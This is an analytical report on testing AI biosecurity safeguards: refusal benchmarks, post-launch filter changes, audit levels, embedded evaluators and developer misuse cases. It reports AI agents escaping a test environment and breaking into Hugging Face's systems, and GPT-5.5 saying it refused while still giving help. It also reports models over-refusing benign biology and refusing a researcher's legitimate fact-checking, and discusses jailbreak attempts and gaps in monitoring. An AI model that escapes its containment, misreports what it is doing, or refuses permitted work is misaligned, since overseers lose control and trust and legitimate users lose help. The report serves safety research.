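| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live dangerous pathogens, evading the screening of DNA orders | Nobody except specially vetted safeguard testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | General methods for engineering and measuring viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The refusal score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that a model refuses. The benign score is the share of the other 144 that it answers. The two scores have to be read together, because a model that refused everything would get 100% on refusals and zero on benign questions.

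The prompts range from short casual questions to long research scenarios. Some avoid naming any pathogen, so a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. SecureBio gives each model every prompt 10 times. If the developer's filter blocks the exchange, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models vote on whether the reply contains the specific information the user requested. A reply that does counts as an answer even if it includes warnings, while a vague reply counts as a refusal. This rule addresses a problem the biologists noticed in GPT-5.5, which sometimes gave useful help while saying it was refusing.

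Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from 10 developers. Refusal scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share. Its mistakes clustered around harmless questions about risky subjects, so this result doesn't show that it refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions. SecureBio later tested GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's limited release and found that it refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the benign ones.

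A breakdown by subject can be more useful to a developer than a total score such as 96%. The same theme accounted for 42 to 45% of the hazardous prompts wrongly answered by each of the four models best at refusing, all from Anthropic. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. SecureBio has withheld the theme's name for safety reasons.

The results also show the limits of one company's safeguards, since someone refused by Claude could try another chatbot. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and only 10 were consistently refused by every model. However, BioTIER does not measure whether answers are correct, and a weaker model's answer may be vague or wrong.

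BioTIER covers single, direct questions in English, but other researchers have tried to test for different kinds of misuse. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a biological hazard. Depending on the model and the software around it, agents refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks, but only 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. A hazard hidden in plausible research seems to be harder to recognise than an openly dangerous request.

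*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single refusal rate can rank models incorrectly. It uses 47 sets of three prompts. Each set keeps the same framing and changes only the level of biological risk. A model that refuses all three prompts in a set is cautious, but its refusals don't show whether it can distinguish between the levels of risk.

Companies' results are hard to compare because so many methods are in use. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the British research institute GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block harmless prompts, and assess each major version of a service separately. Separate assessments would cover pairs such as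 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share a model but not its safeguards.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM*, a standard for what model reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Better disclosure could help outsiders judge a test more fairly, though the report would still describe the safeguards only as they were when the test was run.

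### Safeguards that change after launch

In July 2026, weeks after the first run, Marshall and colleagues retested four models with the same prompts and marking. Three models' refusal scores changed sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%.

Google DeepMind had placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but had added precautions anyway. In the first run, all the refusals came from the model itself. By July, almost all came from a separate filter, which suggests that Google had added or tightened one after launch. Anyone relying on the launch report by then would have thought the safeguards were weaker than they were.

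SecureBio now repeats the test regularly and publishes the results on a dashboard. On 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts (about 54 of 144), far below the lowest score among the 52 models in the original study. On 5 November, it answered 56.7% (about 82), and its refusal score remained near 99%.

SecureBio traced the improvement to Anthropic's filters blocking fewer questions, not to a change in the model's behaviour. Anthropic wrote in its 9 November system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that it had continued to reduce false alarms. The repeated runs therefore give some independent support to Anthropic's claim that it could loosen its filters without weakening them, but only for direct questions, because BioTIER doesn't test whether the new filters are easier to jailbreak.

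Grok 4.7's refusal score, by contrast, fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later. It answered about 80 of the 398 hazardous prompts, up from about 46, and slightly more of the benign ones. This change also came from the filters. No launch report could have included it, because it happened after launch. Customers who asked only harmless questions would hardly have noticed it.

Such monitoring can't show why a company changed a filter, or whether it did so deliberately. It also covers only the services that SecureBio can query. A company might train a model to do well on the benchmark, so the authors withheld some prompts during development to help detect this.

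### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose testers put 300 hazardous requests to a model and it refuses all of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the refusals could have happened by chance. If the safeguard fails on a proportion *p* of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%.

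With no failures in *n* tests, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 tests, the bound is about 1%.

The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the requests the safeguard will face. Asking the same question 10 times doesn't give 10 independent tests, since a model will often treat it the same way each time. BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts produce 3,980 replies per model, but these contain much less information than replies to 3,980 different prompts would. A safeguard that fails on one question may also fail on others about the same subject. If the 300 requests had omitted the theme on which most models failed, the testers would have calculated a reassuring bound despite a serious weakness in the safeguard.

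Attackers are an even bigger problem for this calculation because they search for requests that work rather than choosing them at random. If a safeguard fails on 0.1% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). A person who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts. A universal jailbreak, once found, may work nearly every time, and 300 clean tests with ordinary requests provide almost no evidence about whether one exists.

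A better test lets the attacker adapt and accounts for the number of attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, automated attackers responded to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI ran this test without the model's production classifiers, which a real user would also have to get past.

Gray Swan's figures on hidden instructions also account for repeated attempts. Across 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures would be lower with only one attempt, so quoting a success rate without the number of attempts can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is.

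Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice and ban an attacker, as UK AISI argued about OpenAI's monitoring. A benchmark tests the safeguards one exchange at a time, so it can't show whether the company would act soon enough.

Even a low failure rate matters when a service has many users. If people send a million hazardous requests, a 1% failure rate means the service answers 10,000 of them. Most of those answers will probably cause no harm, because many people who ask are curious or doing legitimate research. But one answer that helps an attacker could matter more than the other 9,999. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent tests without a failure. Specialists can't write that many by hand, which is one reason to use automated attackers.

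A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless biology questions turns away 100,000 out of every 10 million, so a company judging its safeguards needs to count false alarms as well as dangerous answers.

### How far are the tests from real-world risk?

Even a perfect measurement of refusals would not show how likely a biological attack is. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years of experience in and around biodefence, reviewed hundreds of papers on AI and biosecurity for a 2026 preprint, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. The preprint mainly examines what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk.

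A high score on written tests does not by itself show that a model can help novices do laboratory work. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of its four knowledge benchmarks. But in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, access to the leading models of 2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at the core tasks.

High scores have also made some of these tests less useful for setting thresholds. When models scored below experts, that was a reason to think they could offer little help. The leading models now score above the expert baselines on SecureBio's dashboard. A model with such a high score might give an attacker real help, or it might mainly be good at answering written questions.

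Marshall and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that studies with people can't replace benchmarks. Such studies are slow, expensive and ethically constrained, whereas a developer can run a benchmark on every new model and repeat it after changing a filter. SecureBio detected the change in Opus 5.5's filters with only two runs, a week apart.

This reply is persuasive when someone uses a benchmark to check whether a safeguard has changed or whether one company's safeguards refuse more than another's, because the benchmark measures these facts about the product fairly directly. It is much less persuasive when someone uses the score to estimate danger. Grok 4.7's refusal score fell by eight or nine percentage points, which shows that hazardous questions were getting through more often, but nobody can convert that fall into a change in the chance of an attack.

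Marshall and colleagues describe the share of hazardous prompts that a model answers as an upper limit on access to information, since some answers may be useless. That is reasonable for the questions as written, but the limit may be too low for a determined user. The test leaves out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English, any of which might get the model to answer a question it first refused.

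Safeguards that block legitimate requests also hinder the people doing this research. Turner used a group of Claude agents to check the facts in his review against the papers it cited. The work went well until the subject matter, which included ways to evade DNA screening, began to trigger refusals. He tried other models, but nearly all of them refused too, so he finished the checking by hand.

SecureBio plans to start grading the accuracy of models' answers to hazardous prompts, and to add jailbreaks, longer conversations and more languages to its tests. It also wants to examine what information models withhold when they refuse harmless questions, and how those refusals hinder scientists.

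## How far can outsiders see inside a developer, and what stands in the way?

The tests described so far examine a model or a finished product. They reveal less about how the company operates, such as which exchanges its classifiers screen, who reads the warnings, or how soon staff close a suspicious account. Outsiders need to see inside the company to check these things, and developers have reasons, some better than others, for limiting that access.

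### Four levels of access

An outside tester's access can range from an ordinary subscription to a desk in the developer's office. Testers with more access can answer more questions about biological safeguards, but even those with the most access can't answer all of them.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Does the service refuse a particular dangerous request? | Could the model have given a useful answer? |
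| Model without safeguards | How much help could an attacker get if the safeguards failed? | Would the company notice the attacker and close the account? |
| Internal documents and logs | What did staff do about the accounts that the software flagged? | Do the logs cover all the traffic? |
| Live internal systems | Does the classifier run on every known route into the model? | Is there a route that nobody has shown the tester? |

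SecureBio needs only the public product for its regular BioTIER runs. UK AISI and SecureBio have used models without safeguards. Neither kind of access shows what happens inside the developer after someone sends a dangerous request.

Documents and logs show outsiders some of what happens inside a developer. Written guidance sets out what the classifiers should block, and review logs can show how long flagged accounts stayed open. But a log contains only what the company's software recorded. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two non-profits that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues,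 2026). Logs of biology requests could have similar gaps, and someone who sees only the logs may not know about them.

A tester with access to live systems can send a harmless, labelled request through the public chatbot, the service for business customers and the tools that contractors use, then see whether the classifier registers each one. This check could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's screening of contractors even if no document mentioned it. But the tester would have needed to know that the contractors' route existed, and a company could fail to disclose a route, either deliberately or by mistake.

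Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about AI risks in general. Many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every use of it, and testing the finished model can't establish that. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from deeper access, but the contractor case supports its argument.

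### How much confidence should an audit give?

An audit of a safeguard deserves more trust if the auditor checked the company's statements rather than accepting them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. The paper defines auditing as checking a developer's safety and security claims, and judging its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

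AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

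Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Suppose a company claims that its biology classifier screens every exchange. In an audit near the bottom of the scale, the auditor might test the classifier thoroughly but accept the company's word on where it runs. At AAL-2, the auditor would want records and interviews to back this up, and would ask about contractors and employees as well as customers. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had misled the auditor, so nobody can currently offer the public that guarantee.

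Auditors who look at the whole company guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part, such as a classifier, and draws conclusions about the whole company.

An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with automated checks of what changes quickly. Biology filters belong in the second group, since SecureBio found that several had changed within weeks.

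The levels are a proposal, and some of the people behind it work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research. The scheme is still useful to readers less enthusiastic about audits, because it requires auditors to state how much of their conclusion depends on unverified claims from the company.

### What companies promise in writing

Developers' own safety frameworks promise much less than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means many of the gaps were technically avoidable.

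The review found few mechanisms for independent oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which is a weaker check than outside vetting because the auditors are the company's own employees. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

Developers' promises about outside testing still leave them room to skip it. Charnock and colleagues quote the current policies of three leading developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible". A company could release a model without any outside test of its biological safeguards and argue that it had followed its policy.

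Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, and acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A company's practice can be better than its documents suggest. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI access well beyond what the phrase "as appropriate" requires.

### Assessors inside the building

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access much like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them the same access as staff who do comparable risk assessments, and letting the developer refuse further requests only if it gives a specific reason.

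The assessors can then compare the documents with what staff tell them and how the systems behave. For example, an engineer may know that a written procedure is no longer used, and a test of the live system can confirm it. Other industries already work this way. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't process animals for human food without a federal inspector present.

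METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and its staff answered his questions throughout. He found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since patched some of them, and none severely undermined the main claims in the company's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

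Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff saw even a redacted version. METR's first public account gave almost no detail about the weaknesses. METR published more in May, in a wider report on several developers, but Charnock and colleagues note that this report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. METR's account also doesn't describe a formal way to escalate a concern if Anthropic had refused to fix something.

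Rein tested systems that monitor AI agents for misbehavior, so his work provides no direct evidence about safeguards against customers who want help with a virus. It does show that an outsider with the right access can find gaps in monitoring that a company's own staff have missed, and a biology classifier could have similar gaps.

METR and Redwood Research ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher each. The researchers saw internal code and documents, spoke to some technical staff, and worked under escort on devices that never left the premises. They again found new weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

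OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors couldn't independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing detail would have helped an attacker or merely embarrassed the company.

Charnock and colleagues want firmer terms, with assessors present continuously and publishing detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. Serious problems would go to a named senior employee, then to the board, and eventually perhaps to a government body. Charnock and colleagues concede that this last step will be difficult to establish while companies can decline to take part.

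### The pledges of September 2026, and whether they cover biology

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, whether or not its rivals did the same. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

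Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge these redactions without revealing what they cover, a right it lacked in the OpenAI pilot.

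Most outsiders get less access than METR, which is in the top tier of the three Anthropic is setting up. Only that tier includes employee-like access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

SecureBio, the evaluator assigned to biology, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which disclosed the contractor gap. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

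SecureBio reviews the biology chapter of Anthropic's report, but it has the least access and the least freedom to publish of the outside groups. It can test whether the company's conclusions follow from the evidence in the chapter. It can't confirm that the classifiers run wherever the report says they do unless it can also examine the live systems. METR may have the access to check this, but Anthropic has given the biology chapter to SecureBio.

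OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose work mainly concerns alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against OpenAI, Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of the assignments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concerns biological misuse.

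Critics say the programme also falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The article also explains that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

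Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the terms don't amount to employee-level access. Judging by the terms made public so far, he is right. The arrangement does have one useful protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its six-person team, which will spend four months at OpenAI, can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what the team didn't see.

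The neglect of biology is understandable after a summer of incidents involving runaway AI agents. Charnock and colleagues also concentrate on how companies use AI internally. They mention biological misuse only in an appendix, where they suggest that on-site work could be a more secure way to test dangerous capabilities. But on-site work would also suit biological safeguards well, because checking coverage, review times and account closures requires access to internal systems. The companies would only need to widen the assignments to include these checks.

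So far companies have granted all this access voluntarily, although Illinois has passed a law requiring annual outside audits and the European Commission has the power to demand access. Even companies willing to grant access face several obstacles, some of them specific to biology.

### Export controls on biological information

Many of the world's leading biosecurity experts are not American. Under US law, giving certain biological information to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how the rule can apply to a company that is only trying to test its model.

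Two sets of regulations apply. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for use as weapons.

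Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public, but a company's confidential test results generally don't qualify. Even a model trained entirely on public text may combine facts in a new way and produce something the rules control. Testers may not know which rules apply to an answer until they have read it.

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are fairly flexible. For some biological technology, companies need no licence to share information with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), almost any transfer to a foreigner needs authorisation, and the exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia don't cover biological agents. A British expert might therefore need the State Department's permission to read some of a model's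 answers but not others.

Permission to use non-American testers can take a month or more, but SecureBio had only eight days with the unreleased versions of GPT-5.5. If permission won't arrive in time, a company can delay its launch, use only American testers or risk civil and criminal penalties. Both departments can issue authorisations lasting several years for named people. These help a permanent team, but not a company that discovers halfway through a test that it needs a specialist who isn't already named.

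Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the departments publish guidance on how the rules apply to genuine safety tests and guarantee response times for licence requests. They also propose a narrow exemption that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists without applying case by case. To qualify, an organisation might have to screen its staff, keep records for the government and accept periodic audits, and the specialists might have to come from countries that the US considers low-risk.

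Guidance alone would leave the licensing requirement in place. An exemption limited to low-risk countries would help least with experts from other countries, who already face the most paperwork, while a broad exemption could release the information the law is meant to contain. It is also unclear how much testing the rules have prevented, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite no count of delayed or cancelled tests. Their main evidence that the rules cause problems in practice is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI called export controls one of the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

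The same rules may also encourage testing. If a public chatbot gives controlled information to a foreign user, its developer might be responsible for an illegal export, so the developer has a reason to check before release whether the model can provide such information. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep that incentive while making the tests easier to run.

### Secrecy and dangerous findings

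An independent biologist without a security clearance can't take part in a government's classified tests or see the results.

Cleared officials can do the classified work themselves and give the company something it can use openly, as with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. In biology, officials might grade a model's answers in a classified setting and tell the developer only which subjects need stronger filters. The company would have to trust their judgment without seeing the reasons, and no outside scientist could check the grading. Clearing more independent experts would reduce this problem, but vetting is slow and the US generally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so many of the foreign specialists affected by export controls would still be excluded.

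Unclassified findings can be dangerous too. A report that explains exactly how a tester obtained help with a pathogen would also show an attacker how to get it, so SecureBio left one BioTIER theme unnamed. Anthropic gives the same reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work.

Brundage and colleagues suggest producing more than one version of a report. The company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text, and the public would get a summary or a redacted copy. This is sensible for biology, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may later work on another's. But it also prevents most scientists from examining the evidence, including those who might notice that the tester had misjudged an answer. And if the full report goes to only one developer, its competitors may keep the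 same weakness.

The developer often decides what is too dangerous to publish, and it has an interest in hiding failures. An assessor who can say publicly that a redaction matters, as METR can at Anthropic, provides some protection against abuse of that power. But readers still learn only that something important is missing.

### Trade secrets and users' privacy

Some of the information assessors most need to judge a safeguard is also commercially valuable. Details of how a company trained its classifier, or which biological data it removed from a model's training, might help a competitor as well as an assessor. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more open as the talks went on.

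Charnock and colleagues describe precautions from other industries that could make companies more comfortable. Assessors can use company laptops, access only the systems they need and leave their notes behind for checking. They can also agree not to join a competitor for a time after the assessment. Similarly, US rules bar some senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised.

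These measures give the developer more control over the outsiders checking it. If the developer can read the outsiders' notes, its staff may hesitate to speak frankly to them. Employment restrictions also make it harder to recruit outsiders from the small number of people who understand both AI safeguards and biology. Charnock and colleagues note that a contract could even let the developer block publication of all the findings, so that the public would learn only the purpose and dates of the visit. They recommend against giving developers that power, although it might persuade a reluctant developer to take part.

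Privacy also limits what outsiders can see. The best evidence of whether an account monitor catches real misuse is in real conversations, which may contain medical details, unpublished research or names. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic. This protects users, most of whom have done nothing wrong, but it prevents METR from reading a sample of conversations to see what the filters missed.

An assessor can learn a good deal without reading anyone's conversations. They can send invented requests through the live system to test whether the classifier covers each route, but they have to guess how real attackers disguise their requests. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could work for simple questions, such as how many flagged biology conversations a human reviewed. It is less reliable for finding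 misuse that the classifier missed, because the AI system may miss it too. Developers could instead let a few vetted assessors read selected conversations on site, with checks on everything they take out, as some research centres do with health records. Users might still object that strangers had read their questions.

### Too little time

Testers often get a model shortly before its launch, when any serious finding would be expensive for the company. In a week, they can run benchmarks and question the model, but they can't learn how the company's filters, account monitoring and review teams work together.

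Even a narrow investigation inside a company can take longer than expected. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face incident, but the work took six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyse, so they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. They also couldn't question the model involved.

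Charnock and colleagues propose continuous access, which removes the deadline. Assessors who already know the systems can start work as soon as something goes wrong and check later whether a fix still works. UK AISI's months of biological testing at OpenAI came close to this arrangement.

The main drawback is the shortage of qualified people. A group that keeps six specialists at one company can't send them to another, and smaller developers may get nobody. Assessors who spend years in the same office may also grow sympathetic to the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest having the assessors' colleagues outside the company review the findings, which would use more of the same scarce expertise. Where continuous access isn't possible, they would accept regular visits, with extra ones after an incident or a major change. Between visits, a company could change a biology filter several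 times without an outsider noticing.

### Testing without permission

Researchers can test a public chatbot without an invitation from its developer, as the GAO did. But the developer's software can't easily distinguish a biologist looking for a flaw in the filters from someone trying to build a weapon. The researcher may lose their account or face legal action.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers' contracts with invited assessors include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within agreed limits. People who test without permission have no such contract. A 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues would extend protection to independent researchers and cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Computer security offers a precedent, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research as authorised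 if it follows their published policy.

The precedent fits biology imperfectly because someone who gets past a biology filter may end up with dangerous instructions, while a software bug can be reported without causing much harm. An attacker could also claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only testers who follow established good practice. That would suit a group like SecureBio better than a lone researcher, who may not know or be able to afford the accepted procedures.

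Invited assessments carry legal risks for companies as well. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer might fear the same for a frank account of its failed safeguards. A company's contract with its assessors can require them to warn it of such a demand and to ask the court for confidentiality, but it can't override a court order. As long as assessments are voluntary, only the companies that invite them take this risk.

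A company also cannot protect a researcher from the government. The Export Administration Regulations forbid Americans anywhere in the world from knowingly providing a service that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith attempt to make a model reveal dangerous knowledge should not count as such a service, but without explicit guidance from the Commerce Department, some researchers may decide not to try.

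## What happens when a developer catches a suspicious user?

When software flags an account, a developer's staff have to decide whether the user is probably an attacker, a researcher testing the safeguards or an ordinary virologist. They also have to decide whether to close the account and whether to tell anyone outside the company.

Outsiders rarely see what developers decide to do about suspicious users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved, and wrote that it was not claiming the scientists intended harm.

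### Anthropic's five cases

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make a more harmful version of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of fever and severe pain. Such research can contribute to vaccines and treatments. The application described civilian researchers, but the work would take place at a military research institute.

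The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, but the subject and the institute worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate further. They found an intermediary platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks the platform used. It also shared its findings with government authorities and the other affected AI developers. The operator regained access within days, and the platform later began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic inferred that the chikungunya research had advanced beyond a funding proposal, because Claude had helped edit some of its written results.

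Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to plan work on highly pathogenic bird flu. It did not explain what drew its attention to the account. Over several weeks, the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals. The plan was at an early stage, but the researcher's data suggested that the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Such work could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but it could also help someone create a strain capable of causing a pandemic.

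Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of research on its stronger models, so the researcher had used only the weakest ones. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was mainly clerical and counted the case as evidence that its safeguards work. That is reasonable, but the researcher had weeks of help before Anthropic closed the account.

Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic traced the operator to infrastructure that a group of banned accounts had also used. One customer had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The project concerned orthopoxviruses, a group that includes the smallpox virus, and the genes they use to disable immune defences. The classifier allowed the work because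 the applicant proposed to weaken a virus by removing such a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's effect.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom compounds, and software to optimise them, to find new painkillers and antidepressants. But the catalogue also included compounds that could cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, mostly for stated medical purposes, and told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. This could be concealment, but scientists also keep unpublished work vague to protect it from competitors.

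The classifier hardly interfered with either toxin project. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to assess experts' work on new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it.

Because the toxin researchers had broken its location rule, Anthropic could act without deciding what they intended. If a scientist in a permitted country did the same work, Anthropic would have to decide whether the biology alone justified a ban.

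Anthropic specifically described telling governments and other developers about only one of the five cases, the chikungunya case. For the others, it said only in general terms that it had shared intelligence "where appropriate". It did not explain whether the chikungunya findings identified individual scientists, or what the authorities did with the findings.

### Why intent stayed unknown

Anthropic's investigators could read what the scientists asked and sometimes work out who employed them. They couldn't see what the employers planned to do with the results, and the scientists themselves may not have known. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the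 programme's real purpose only after a promotion.

A user who openly asks for help with an attack is easier to judge, but Anthropic argues that such users are often unsophisticated. A capable weapons programme could describe its work as vaccine research, just as a vaccine laboratory would.

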